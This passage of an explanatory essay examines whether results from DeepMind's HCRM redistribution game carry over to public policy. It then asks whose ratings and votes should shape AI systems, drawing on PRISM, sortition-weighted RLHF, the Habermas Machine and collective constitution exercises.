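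Within the same sample, whether HCRM beat the liberal egalitarian rule depended on how unequal the groups were. HCRM's share of the vote was 47.4 per cent under the most unequal conditions and 64.5 per cent in equal groups. That 17-point difference is nearly four times HCRM's overall lead, so a population that voted only slightly differently could reverse the overall result.

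## Do choices in a short game carry over to public policy?

Even if DeepMind had recruited a perfect cross-section of British and American adults, and all of them had finished the game, the votes would show only which rule adults in the two countries prefer after half an hour of play, to within a few percentage points. Policymakers would still need to find out how the same adults would feel about a rule that affected their wages or pensions.

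EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for researchers who run experiments, uses a 2002 definition that divides external validity into four parts. A result may not hold for other people, other treatments (here, the redistribution rules), other outcomes or other settings.

| | In the DeepMind games | In public policy |
|---|---|---|
| People | Paid volunteers from two websites | Everyone the policy affects |
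| Treatment | A formula for sharing coins that players chose to give | A law on taxes, fees or benefits |
| Outcome | A vote on four more rounds | Support over years, and effects on work and income |
| Setting | Random endowments, small sums, anonymous strangers | Partly earned incomes, large sums, neighbours and colleagues |

Perfect recruitment would fix only the first row. Reweighting can help with a feature of the setting if that feature varied within the experiment, as inequality did. The (10, 2, 2, 2) groups had a Gini coefficient of 0.38, a level of inequality that Koster and colleagues compare to present-day Russia's. (A coefficient of 0 means everyone has the same.) Anyone interested in a very unequal society can therefore give those groups more weight. But every player got their endowment by chance, so reweighting can't show how people who had earned theirs would vote.

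### Earned money and windfalls

The house money effect, named after gamblers who play more freely with the casino's money, is the tendency to treat unearned money differently from earned money. Hackinger (2024), in *Cognitive ability and the house money effect in public goods games*, reports that people in dictator games usually give away less if they had to earn the money first. Most studies of public goods games find no difference, including a 2005 experiment by Cherry, Kroll and Shogren in which participants earned their endowments by answering questions from a business-school admission test.

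Some analyses did find that the source of the money matters, but in opposite directions. In a study of 83 participants, *Origin of Endowments in Public Good Games* (Muehlbacher and Kirchler, 2009) found that people contributed less when their endowments had taken more effort to earn. But Hackinger describes a reanalysis of one of the studies that had found no difference, in which people playing with windfall money were more likely to contribute nothing.

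Hackinger's own experiment suggests one reason for the confusion. He gave students in Munich a sheet of 150 circles. One group had to colour in only 15, because most were already filled in, and another had to colour in 135. Every student who finished received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a fund shared by three people. Students with the easy task contributed 55 per cent of their tokens and those with the hard task 48 per cent, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.21).

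The students also answered three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Among those who got at least one wrong, contributions were 63 per cent after the easy task and 44 per cent after the hard one. Among those who solved all three, the figures were 48 and 55 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. These comparisons rest on 18 to 35 students each, so they need repeating before anyone relies on them. If they hold up, the average effect of earning depends on who is playing. In this sample 40 per cent solved all three puzzles, and a population with fewer such people would show a larger drop in contributions.

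HCRM also had to win votes, so how people vote matters as well as how much they contribute. In the working paper *Equality, Equity and Incentives*, Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues (2010) let groups of three vote on how much of a shared fund to pay out in proportion to contributions, with the rest divided equally. The players had 5, 10 and 15 tokens a round, and the fund doubled whatever they put in. A quiz determined the endowments in half of the groups that voted, and chance determined them in the other half.

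The design lets a group make earnings nearly equal without giving selfish players a reason to withhold tokens. If everyone contributes everything and the whole fund is divided in proportion to contributions, the players earn 10, 20 and 30 tokens. If only 30 per cent is divided that way and the rest is split equally, they earn 17, 20 and 23, and each still gains a little from every token contributed. Even so, *Equality, equity and incentives* (Balafoutas, Kocher and colleagues, 2013), the published version, reports less support for redistribution, and less cooperation, when endowments were earned. According to the working paper, both the poorest and the richest players voted for more equality when chance had set the endowments, after otherwise identical histories of play. Only 12 groups of each kind voted, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

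Earning also seems to affect how people feel about free riders. In *Luck or merit?*, Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (2025) recruited 380 people in the UK through Prolific for a game much closer to DeepMind's. They played in groups of four for ten rounds, with two players in each group having 20 tokens a round and two having 80. First, everyone translated made-up words into number codes. In some groups the two best performers became the rich players, and in others chance decided. In a third set, players knew only that there was a 50 per cent chance that each method had been used.

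In 41 of the 95 groups, players could vote each round to fine everyone a percentage of the tokens they kept. Each token in the fund returned 0.5 tokens to every player, so contributing a token was more profitable than keeping it under a fine of 60 or 80 per cent, but not under a fine of 30 per cent. Poor players voted for fines more often when inequality came from luck than when it came from performance, while rich players voted much the same way in both cases.

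These results suggest that HCRM's compensation for poorer players and its penalty for free riders are both more attractive when endowments come from luck. If players had earned their endowments, HCRM might lose votes to the libertarian rule, which compensates nobody, and gain some against strict egalitarian sharing, which ignores contributions. The liberal egalitarian rule also compensates poorer players, so the penalty would matter most in that vote, and HCRM could lose its narrow lead if players liked penalties less. The comparison with fines is imperfect because Chaudhuri and colleagues' fines destroyed money, whereas HCRM redistributes a free rider's forfeited money to the other players, so poorer players have an extra reason to like it.

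Real incomes depend on both luck and effort, and nobody can fully separate the two. The groups that did not know whether luck or performance had set their endowments behaved much like the groups whose endowments were set by performance. If voters treat real incomes the same way, an endowment set purely by chance does not represent a salary well.

### What a vote was worth

The DeepMind games paid at most £8 for 34 rounds, including a fixed fee. If earnings were spread evenly, the four rounds that depended on the vote were worth no more than 94p to a player who earned the maximum. If one rule paid a fifth more than the other, the difference between them would be about 16p. Each vote changed a rule's chance of being chosen by 25 percentage points, so voting for the less profitable rule would cost a player about 4p on average.

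With so little money at stake, people can easily vote on principle, or carelessly. Voting on principle can cost even less in a national vote on taxes, so the larger sums involved would not necessarily make people vote more selfishly. Suppose a tax change would cost a citizen £1,000, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Voting for the change then costs her, on average, a hundredth of a penny. By this measure, players had more reason than citizens do to vote for their own earnings, and their answers about which referee left them better off were in fact the best predictor of their votes.

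Higher stakes are more likely to change contributions. Someone who puts money into a shared fund gives up the full amount, however many other people take part. A head player who gives 8 coins out of 10 to a fund risks a few pence, but he may be much less trusting with a month's salary. If head players contributed less under every rule, all four players would base their votes on different experiences.

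Most real votes do not use a weighted lottery, which gave players no reason to vote tactically. In a referendum, 51 per cent of the vote is enough to impose a rule on everyone. In a general election, voters usually choose between parties with positions on many other issues, so a popular tax rule can lose because the party proposing it is unpopular.

Even with the lottery, players could act strategically by using their contributions to influence each other's votes. Balafoutas and colleagues found that when only a small part of the fund depended on contributions, the richest players held tokens back, even where contributing would have earned them more immediately, and so pushed their groups towards a rule that suited them better. Head players in the DeepMind games could do the same, because they knew before the first referee appeared that a vote was coming. A head player who disliked one referee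 could withhold coins for ten rounds and let the tail players conclude that this referee was bad for everyone. Wealthy people who threaten to move abroad if taxes rise are using a similar tactic, so the game may be more realistic in this respect than its designers intended.

### Half an hour with strangers

Players also knew that their endowments would stay the same until the end, whereas citizens are less certain of their future incomes. A student may expect to be well paid at 40, and a surgeon may lose her income through illness. Even a selfish person may vote to compensate the poor if she could become poor herself, but a head player had no such reason. The game could therefore understate support for compensation, while random endowments could overstate it, and the data do not show which effect is larger.

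Each round took less than a minute, and players had ten rounds to find out how a referee behaved. That is enough time to discover that small contributions earn almost nothing under HCRM, but it may not be enough to show whether head players would eventually tire of HCRM, or whether groups would settle into full cooperation and stop noticing the penalty. The players were anonymous and chose their contributions privately. People who share an irrigation channel or an office kitchen can complain to a free rider, refuse to help him later or embarrass him in front of others. Where such pressure works, a formal penalty adds less, and people may resent it.

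The players were not told the rules and could only infer them from play. Koster and colleagues note that people sometimes choose differently when they read a description than when they learn from experience, especially when risk is involved. A government has to publish its tax rules, and opponents will describe them in the least flattering terms. A plain description of HCRM would include its penalty for contributing less than about half, which might alarm voters who would never have noticed it while playing.

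The players' ratings give some reason to expect a difference. Players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than strict egalitarian sharing, which Koster and colleagues call perhaps incongruous. Equal sharing is a very simple rule, but a player who doesn't know it sees only that her payout goes up and down with other people's contributions, however much she gives. Explaining the rules would probably improve these ratings more for equal sharing than for HCRM, though it wouldn't necessarily win equal sharing any votes.

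The players also didn't know that an AI system had designed one of the referees. Koster and colleagues leave open whether people would accept such a referee if they knew. People might prefer a human referee simply because it is human, or they might trust a machine more with a task that seems too complex for humans.

Every session began with ten rounds of equal sharing, which could have made any other rule look good or bad by comparison. The researchers say they ran further sessions that added a block of the libertarian rule before the vote, and that HCRM still won in all the conditions they checked, but they did not publish those results.

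### From a payout formula to a tax

So far we have kept the rule the same and changed its surroundings. In practice, someone would have to turn HCRM into a policy, and that policy would be a different treatment. *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* proposes a method for spotting problems at this stage, called mechanism mapping. You write down the steps by which a policy is supposed to work, then identify the assumptions behind each step about the place where the policy will operate. The map for HCRM might look like this.

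| Step | Why it worked in the game | What could go wrong outside |
|---|---|---|
| The rule compares contributions with endowments | The computer knew every endowment | A tax office sees what people earn, but not what they could have earned |
| Low contributors get almost nothing back | The fund paid out only coins | Public money also pays for roads and hospitals, which are hard to withhold |
| People contribute more to avoid this | They could only give coins or keep them | They can hide income, move it between years or leave |
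| Voters give the rule credit | They had just tried both rules | They rarely live under both policies |

The first step is probably the hardest to reproduce. Suppose a surgeon could earn £120,000 but works half-time for £60,000 and pays £30,000 into a common fund. If her endowment is what she earns, she has contributed half and passes HCRM's threshold, but if it is what she could earn, she has contributed a quarter and gets almost nothing back. Players in the game could not choose to work less, so this ambiguity did not arise.

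Timing causes another difficulty, because HCRM has no memory. Someone with 10 coins a year who gives 2 one year and 3 the next falls below the threshold both times. If she gives nothing the first year and 5 the next, she gives the same total but gets a payout in the second year. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study in which simulated workers learned a similar trick. An AI system called the AI Economist set their taxes, and they learned to lower their bills by moving income from one tax year to another.

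More simulations would not settle how people would respond if HCRM were used as a tax. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that results from simulated players are only as good as the model and its fit to the data. DeepMind trained its virtual players on data from people who could not hide their coins, so simulations with those players can't show how often people would try to hide them.

The closest real counterpart to the game may be a workers' cooperative or a profit-sharing scheme rather than a tax system. Balafoutas and colleagues compare their game to dividing rewards within a business as well as within a society. Members of a cooperative or profit-sharing scheme can often see what their colleagues put in, and the group can decide how to divide the proceeds. Fewer steps in the mapping from the game would therefore fail there than in a tax system.

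### What half an hour can establish

Chaudhuri and colleagues report that some readers of their earlier drafts doubted whether an experiment could capture something as complicated as inequality. They reply that surveys often measure attitudes rather than behaviour, that useful natural experiments are rare, and that real data seldom reveal how much of someone's wealth came from luck. This is a good reason to run experiments, since only an experimenter can assign endowments by merit in one group and by chance in another. But neither this control nor the weaknesses of other methods shows that the results hold elsewhere.

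In Zurich, students' laboratory gifts correlated only weakly with their real donations and explained about 8 per cent of the variation in their ranking as donors, so they are a poor guide to individuals. A policy-maker, however, needs to predict what a majority will choose. The laboratory majority can still match the real one when individual choices are erratic, provided the errors cancel out. But it can be wrong if everyone becomes a little less willing to share once the money is their own, even though the same people remain the most generous.

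Some conclusions don't depend on the game resembling public policy. One clear case is enough to show that people can prefer an unfamiliar rule to equal sharing or to the libertarian rule. Koster and colleagues found such a case among people who received their endowments by chance, played for small sums and learned the rules through experience.

The search also found a rule outside the researchers' own two-parameter family, which gives a cooperative deciding how to share its profits another option. Chaudhuri and colleagues cite the economist Vernon Smith's 1976 view that an experiment can serve as a test before a field trial. In a field trial of HCRM, the cooperative's members might read the rule, use it for a year with money they had earned, and then vote on whether to keep it.

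## Does changing who is sampled change the AI system?

Different pilot participants could have changed HCRM itself, because their play trained the virtual players whose votes shaped the rule. The later voters couldn't change HCRM, although a different group could have reversed its narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule. Researchers can repeat the vote with other people if the voters were unusual, but they have to train the system again if the pilot participants were. Even a vote by the entire public would show only whether people liked the rule that came out of the pilots, not which rule other pilot participants would have led to.

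### One voting formula for everyone

Koster and colleagues built every virtual player from the same neural network and gave them all the same voting formula. The players could still vary somewhat in how they played, because the network could retain information from earlier rounds and gave a probability for each possible contribution. A virtual player that began by keeping most of its coins could go on doing so.

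The voting formula allowed much less variation among virtual players. Any two with the same relative payouts under both rules had the same probability of choosing either one. No virtual player could favour equal shares on principle, or vote against a rule because it had treated somebody else harshly. Real participants' views about fairness helped predict their votes, but training did not account for those views separately.

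The pilot participants' tastes entered the formula through the choice to have virtual players vote according to relative payout. Suppose two rules differ only in that, over a whole (10, 2, 2, 2) game, one moves 2 coins from the head player to a tail player. The tail player's relative payout rises by 1, which raises the probability of a vote for that rule from 50 to 80 per cent. The head player's relative payout falls by only 0.2, which lowers the probability from 50 to 43 per cent. The transfer gains the rule 0.23 votes on average, so training favours it. If the pilot participants had instead voted according to the number of coins they received, the gain and the loss would have cancelled out, and a system trained on such people would have been rewarded less for compensating poorer players.

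How strongly virtual players cared about relative payout seems to have mattered less. Koster and colleagues set the formula's slope at 1.4 but report that a wide range of values led to similar rules. This suggests that the rules would change little for a population that cares somewhat more or less about relative payout, but it doesn't tell us what would happen with a population that cares about something else.

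The virtual players also had to react to payment rules that no pilot participant had experienced, because the system tried new ones as it learned. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that models built by imitation can perform quite poorly outside their training data. Such models also miss when a whole group moves from one stable pattern to another, as when enough people have bought a telephone that everyone else wants one too. In the investment game, a group might similarly shift from widespread free riding to widespread cooperation.

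Training data can leave out types of people as well as types of rules. If hardly any retired people played in the pilots, the network had little data on how a retired player would respond the first time HCRM paid her nothing. She might contribute more or stop contributing altogether.

The DeepMind researchers came closest to changing the sample when they replaced people with simulated "rational" players, which produced a less popular rule in unequal groups. That is a much bigger change than swapping younger people for older ones. Chatbot researchers have come closer to that kind of swap.

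### Letting different committees pick a chatbot

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected the personal details that the DeepMind experiments lacked. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific and asked about their age, education, religion and values. The participants then held conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. A code links each rating to the participant's profile.

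Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States. They call these samples census-representative, though they found some skew after collecting the data and could only partly correct it. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the same data, describes the samples as matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The match covers only those three characteristics, and everyone in the samples was an English-speaking Prolific user. Across all 1,500 participants, 59 per cent had a university degree and 7 per cent were 65 or over.

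Kirk and colleagues tested whether it matters whom developers ask by simulating committees that each chose one model for everybody. Some committees were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from a national sample, and others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each committee picked the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then calculated how satisfied the whole sample would be with that model, and did the same for women and non-binary people, non-white people and younger people. They repeated the draw many times because any single committee's result might be due to chance.

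Smaller committees were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Committees drawn from one group also tended to pick models that people outside it liked less. In the American data, committees of men did worse for the whole sample than committees drawn from everyone, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of satisfaction.

Committees of 100 white people were an exception to this pattern. They appeared to choose better for the whole American sample than representative committees of the same size, but worse for non-white people. An invented example shows how a less representative committee could do better for the population. Suppose white people make up 60 per cent of a population and rate model X 2 points above model Y on average, while everyone else rates X 2 points below Y. For the population as a whole, X is better by 0.4 points.

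| Committee of 100 | Average lead of X among people like its members | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|
| White people only | 2 points | 79% |
| Representative | 0.4 points | 56% |

These chances assume that individuals' preferences between the models have a standard deviation of 25 points, so a committee's average has a typical error of 2.5 points. The white committee picks the model the population prefers on average more reliably because its members agree more, but that is also the model the other 40 per cent like less. A high average score therefore can't show that a committee, or a group of pilot players, represented everybody well.

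Many people would have preferred a different model, whichever one a committee picked. When the model that American participants chose most often appeared alongside three others drawn at random, they picked it 45 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The test doesn't show how different raters would have changed a model during training, because the committees chose among finished models. It also leaves out people who would never join Prolific, because the same Prolific sample supplied both the representative committees and the "population" whose satisfaction with each choice was scored.

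Kirk and colleagues also ranked the models separately by region. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, while a model from the French company Mistral rose seven among those from Africa. These shifts could reflect real differences between regions, but PRISM has only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa, and they found that even random samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings. The rankings also depended on what people talked about, much as HCRM's share of the vote depended on the mix of endowments. A model called Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could discuss anything, and Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse.

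Some participants disagreed about what an AI system should be like. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed the instructions that PRISM's participants wrote for an imaginary AI model. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other value. Those who wanted truthfulness meant different things by it, such as claims with sources, expert opinion or a willingness to state unpopular views. Some wanted a model to behave like a human, and others wanted the opposite.

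The instructions averaged only 40 words, so someone who didn't mention truthfulness may still want it. Their short length doesn't explain the direct conflicts between instructions as easily. A better sample would give developers a more accurate count of the people on each side, but a single model would still have to behave one way or the other by default.

### Choosing the raters by lottery

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained models on different selections of PRISM's participants. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings.) They borrowed sortition from citizens' assemblies, which means choosing a decision-making panel by lottery, usually with quotas so that it resembles the population.

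The researchers drew a panel from the 1,394 participants whose ratings they could use, with quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a category containing 20 per cent of adults had to make up between 18 and 22 per cent of the panel. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members. The quotas covered one characteristic at a time, so a panel could have the right number of Black members and the right number of members over 65 without having any Black members over 65.

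Many different panels can meet the same quotas, so the researchers needed a fair way to choose one. They used a procedure called LEXIMIN, which sets the probability of drawing each possible panel. It makes the chance of selection as high as possible for the person with the lowest chance, then for the person with the next lowest, and so on. For example, if a pool has one non-graduate and three graduates, and the panel needs one of each, the non-graduate has to serve. Always picking the same graduate would meet the quotas but give the other two no chance. LEXIMIN gives each graduate a one-in-three chance.

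Sana and colleagues drew one panel of 145 people from the lottery and used their ratings to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama that had not yet been trained as a chatbot. The training made the answers that raters preferred more likely and the answers they rejected less likely. Each member had equal influence, regardless of how many answers they had rated.

They trained another model on everyone's ratings but weighted each person by their chance of selection. In the small example, the non-graduate would have a weight of 1 and each graduate a weight of one third. This resembles post-stratification, except that the weights come from the lottery. The two approaches have a precise connection. Training tries to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly a model fits the raters' preferences. If Lᵢ is the average loss for person i, πᵢ is that person's chance of selection and k is the size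 of the panel, then

expected loss for a panel = (1/k) × Σ πᵢLᵢ

The example has three equally likely panels, each containing the non-graduate and one graduate. The non-graduate supplies half of every panel's loss, and each graduate supplies half of one panel's loss. Averaged over the three panels, the non-graduate counts for a half and each graduate for a sixth. The weights, 1 for the non-graduate and one third for each graduate, give the same shares when divided by 2. Weighting everyone therefore gives the model the same goal, on average, as repeatedly drawing panels.

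For comparison, the researchers trained one model on unweighted data from the full pool and another on data from the 230 people in PRISM's representative American subset. They tested all the models against 75 principles that another project, Collective Constitutional AI, had gathered from about 1,000 American adults. GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked each set of the models' answers five times, in shuffled order.

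| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Panel over full pool | 61.8% | 60.2–63.4 |
| Panel over American subset | 57.6% | 56.1–59.2 |
| Weighted pool over full pool | 52.0% | 50.6–53.4 |

Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative set of raters produces models that better reflect the values of a representative public. When the researchers repeated the work with two smaller versions of Llama, the models ranked in the same order.

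### Why the panel may have won

Against the full pool, the weighted pool scored 2 points above an even split, while a typical panel scored nearly 12 points above. If a representative mix of people explained the panel's advantage, the two should have scored about the same. The mix could still be the explanation, because a model trained on the average of many panels needn't perform like the average of many models, each trained on one panel. But the gap is large enough to make other explanations worth checking.

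The panel may have succeeded by luck. The intervals come from resampling GPT-5.2's rankings, so they don't cover the chance that another lottery would have produced a less successful panel. If you drew 145 people at random from a pool split evenly on a question, about one panel in three would be divided more unevenly than 54 to 46. Sana and colleagues say that averaging over several panels could reduce this variation, but they chose to train on one because a citizens' assembly would meet only once.

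The models also differed in how often they saw the same ratings. The researchers gave each model the same number of training steps, enough to go through the full pool's comparisons twice. They repeated the smaller datasets to fill the time, which gives these averages:

| Training data | People | Comparisons | Uses of each comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pool, weighted or not | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 |
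| American subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 |
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 |

The models trained with more repetition did better, so repetition could explain much of the ranking. Sana and colleagues noticed that the two smaller datasets had changed their models more, so they retrained those models with fewer steps to make the changes about as large as those from the full pool. The ranking stayed the same. This makes repetition a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the shorter training still used each of the panel's comparisons about 12 times. Training a model on 145 people picked at random without quotas would have separated the effect of who was on the panel from the effect of its size, but the study doesn't report doing this.

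Only 56 of the panel's 145 members came from PRISM's American recruitment. The researchers needed people from other countries to fill the quotas, so 27 came from the British recruitment and the rest from elsewhere. Yet a model trained on this panel beat one trained only on the American subset in a test of American principles. Perhaps it helped that the panel matched Americans on religion and education as well as age, gender and ethnicity. But British and American churchgoers may want different things from an AI system, and the quotas would treat them as interchangeable.

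Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN itself may have helped, because it gives people in scarce categories a reasonable chance of selection. That is a good property for a lottery, but it can't do much to explain the success of one panel, because training used only the ratings of the 145 people drawn. If another procedure had picked the same 145, it would have produced the same training data.

GPT-5.2 ranked the answers, with no human judges. Its five rankings were fairly consistent, which shows that its judgments were stable but not that the American public would agree with them. PRISM was the models' only conversational training data, so some answers may have won because they were more fluent rather than closer to the principles. Sana and colleagues call for human judges in future work.

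The contrast between the weighted and unweighted pools is probably the most informative, though the least dramatic. Both pools contained the same people and comparisons, and their models received the same amount of training, so neither repetition nor chance differences in who was sampled can explain the difference in results. The weighted model won 52 per cent of the time. Even this small lead may not come entirely from demographic balance, because the weighted version also gave each person equal influence, while the unweighted one gave more influence to people who had supplied more comparisons.

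A small effect in this study doesn't mean that composition hardly matters in general, because the weights couldn't bring in anyone from outside Prolific.

### A system that worked with a representative sample

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a system called the Habermas Machine on an ordinary online sample and then tested it on a representative one. The system helps small groups who disagree on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, find common ground. Each person writes a short opinion. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the winning statement. Members can then criticise the statement, and the system revises it.

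The training participants were 2,110 people in the UK, recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. Group members endorsed the system's statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided after the process. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a demographically representative UK sample, and the system performed equally well.

This result is encouraging for convenience samples, though the test was fairly easy. The online participants resembled the UK population reasonably well, except that they included too few people over 65, so the two samples may not have differed much. The researchers also changed who tested the system but not who trained it. The result therefore shows that a system trained on a convenience sample can work for a more representative one, but not that training on the representative sample would have produced the same system.

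The Habermas Machine also has an advantage over HCRM because it receives each person's opinion before predicting what that person will like. It can therefore respond to someone whose views were rare in its training data. HCRM's only information about a player was her endowment and contribution. A system that takes people's opinions as input should depend less on whether its training sample had the right mix of opinions. It can still serve some people worse than others, for instance if it misinterprets those who write in a dialect that was uncommon in training.

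### Training the rule twice

Researchers could test directly whether HCRM depends on who took part in the pilots. They would recruit two groups, such as people under 35 and people over 60, and train a separate rule on each group's play. They would also need to learn what each group's votes depend on, rather than assume that both vote based on relative payout. New players from both age groups would then try the two rules and vote between them.

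If each age group preferred the rule trained on its own members, who took part in the pilots would matter, and the researchers would have to decide how to balance the two groups. If both groups preferred the same rule, or had no preference, a convenience sample would look much safer, at least for age. The votes alone would not be enough, because two rules can differ by chance even when the same people train them. The researchers should therefore train at least two rules on each group and check whether rules from different groups differ more than rules from the same group.

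That makes four training runs. HCMD-zero needed 1,656 people and about $40,000 to produce one rule, so four would cost about $160,000, not counting the final vote. Participants might also behave differently if they knew the experiment's purpose. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that people who know their behaviour will train a system may try to sway the result. For example, older players who wanted a rule that suited older people could change how they played to influence the training, and their behaviour would then no longer reflect only their preferences.

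## Which population should the sample represent?

If HCRM turned out to depend on the pilot participants' ages, the researchers would have to decide how many older people to recruit. People over 65 make up nearly a fifth of Britain's population but only about a tenth of the world's, so a sample that matches one can't match the other, and better sampling methods don't help researchers choose between them.

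The question of which population to represent hardly arises inside the DeepMind game, because the four players who voted on a referee then had to play under it. A chatbot has users in many countries and affects people who have never used it, so someone has to choose which of these people the sample should represent.

The choice of population can change the result even if everyone in it votes. In W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Amanda Askell, the main author of the document that guides Anthropic's chatbot Claude, recalls someone pointing out that Claude avoids mentioning religion when people talk about grief. Suppose 70 per cent of religious people and 30 per cent of everyone else want a chatbot to mention religion in those conversations. The shares of religious people in this table are also invented.

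| Population | Religious | Want the chatbot to raise religion |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's users | 40% | 46% |
| Citizens of its home country | 55% | 52% |
| Everyone in the world | 80% | 62% |

The users would vote against the idea, and the other two populations would vote for it.

### Users, citizens and everyone affected

Users are the easiest people for a developer to reach. When Anthropic invited Claude.ai users to describe how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, nearly 81,000 took part, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. The company published the findings in March 2026. Users know the product and will notice if it changes, but a sample of them leaves out the complaints of people who disliked it enough to leave. Users can also want things that harm others. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes Yemeni soldiers using Claude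 to help design missile-guidance software before Anthropic banned the accounts. A sample of users could have included those soldiers, but it would probably have left out most of the people a missile might hit.

A second candidate is the citizens of one state, which already has a list of its members and the power to enforce what they decide. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected people from across the United States. After three months of training, they would choose three constitutions, documents that set out the values and rules a developer trains a model to follow. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. American taxpayers pay for those contracts, so it is reasonable to ask Americans. However, Frazier also expects large firms and other buyers to prefer models that meet the same standard.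 If he is right, people in other countries might also end up using models whose values 100 Americans had chosen.

The population can also be narrower than a state's citizens. In 2026 California invited its residents to comment on AI and work, and planned to select a smaller group for live discussions. EIN Presswire's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* describes this group as "reflective of the California workforce". A sample of the workforce suits a question about jobs, but it leaves out teenagers who will be looking for work in a few years.

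Conitzer and colleagues start from a wider stakeholder population, everyone an AI system will affect. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI similarly wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development that represents the diversity of humanity. Including everyone affected brings in the people within range of the missile, but also people with very little at stake. A chatbot that improves job applications affects everybody who applies for the same jobs without it, and it isn't obvious that each of them should count as much as someone who relies on the chatbot every day. Votes could be weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose, but that would require a way to measure each person's stake.

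A narrower principle includes only the people who are subject to a rule. If a workers' cooperative used HCRM to share its profits, its members would be subject to it, while a nearby café that sells fewer lunches when they earn less would only be affected by it. The distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot doesn't give people orders. But if an employer uses one to sort job applications, the applicants are subject to its judgments even if they have never used it.

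Some of those affected can't take part. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might have to speak for small children and animals, and the same could apply to people not yet born. It is hard to say how many votes these representatives should have. About 130 million babies are born each year, so births over the next 60 years will roughly equal the number of people alive now. If representatives had one vote per future person, they would hold about half of all votes, and whoever appointed them would have enormous power. Their judgments would also be hard to check. Researchers could check parents' guesses about a child's views by asking her when she turns 18, but they can't ask people born in 2080 in time to change a decision made today.

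### Whom developers have asked

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked American adults to help write a constitution for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, report that 1,002 people took part through the online platform Polis. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on proposed rules, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. The organisers give an average of 34 votes per person, but that looks like the average per statement. They removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, which left 275.

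Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how the project's organisers chose the population themselves. They considered recruiting through social media advertisements, their own contacts, and groups such as Black in AI whose members could recruit others. They chose a representative sample of American adults as a reasonable and manageable first step. Huang and colleagues say that such a project must define its public explicitly, so that nobody assumes the results apply to everyone.

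The sample matched American adults on age, gender, income and geography, but people could join only if they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. In pilots without this requirement, confused participants had submitted off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the requirement would not bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. This figure only weakly supports the assumption, since many people who have heard of ChatGPT will not have discussed it in the past month. The sample is better described as a sample of Americans who were already talking about AI.

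Even these participants may not have known enough. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues that the organisers gave people too little context, citing statements such as "AI should be more convenient". A few vague suggestions are to be expected when a thousand people can write whatever they like, but organisers still have to choose whether to try to represent the public as it is or as it would be after learning about the subject.

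OpenAI recruited more widely for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people living in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. Their rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has around 4 per cent of the world's population, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that this introduced selection bias. The severity of the bias depends on the target population, which OpenAI leaves unclear. It says that AI should benefit "all of humanity", and that its systems should reflect the values of "all the people we serve". The group has about eight times too many Americans to represent humanity, but it might have roughly the right number to represent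 OpenAI's users.

| Exercise | Target population | People | Recruitment and criteria | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | American adults | 1,002 | Survey company; matched on age, gender, income and geography; had to be familiar with AI | Trained a research model |
| OpenAI's Model Spec exercise, 2025 | People worldwide | About 1,000 | Residents of 19 countries who could read English | OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest |
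| Anthropic's user study, published 2026 | Claude.ai users | Nearly 81,000 | Open invitation to users | Published findings; Anthropic says such research informs changes to Claude |
| Engaged California, 2026 | Californians, then the state's workforce | Open sign-up, then a smaller group | Volunteers, with a selected group for live discussions | Report on possible state policies |

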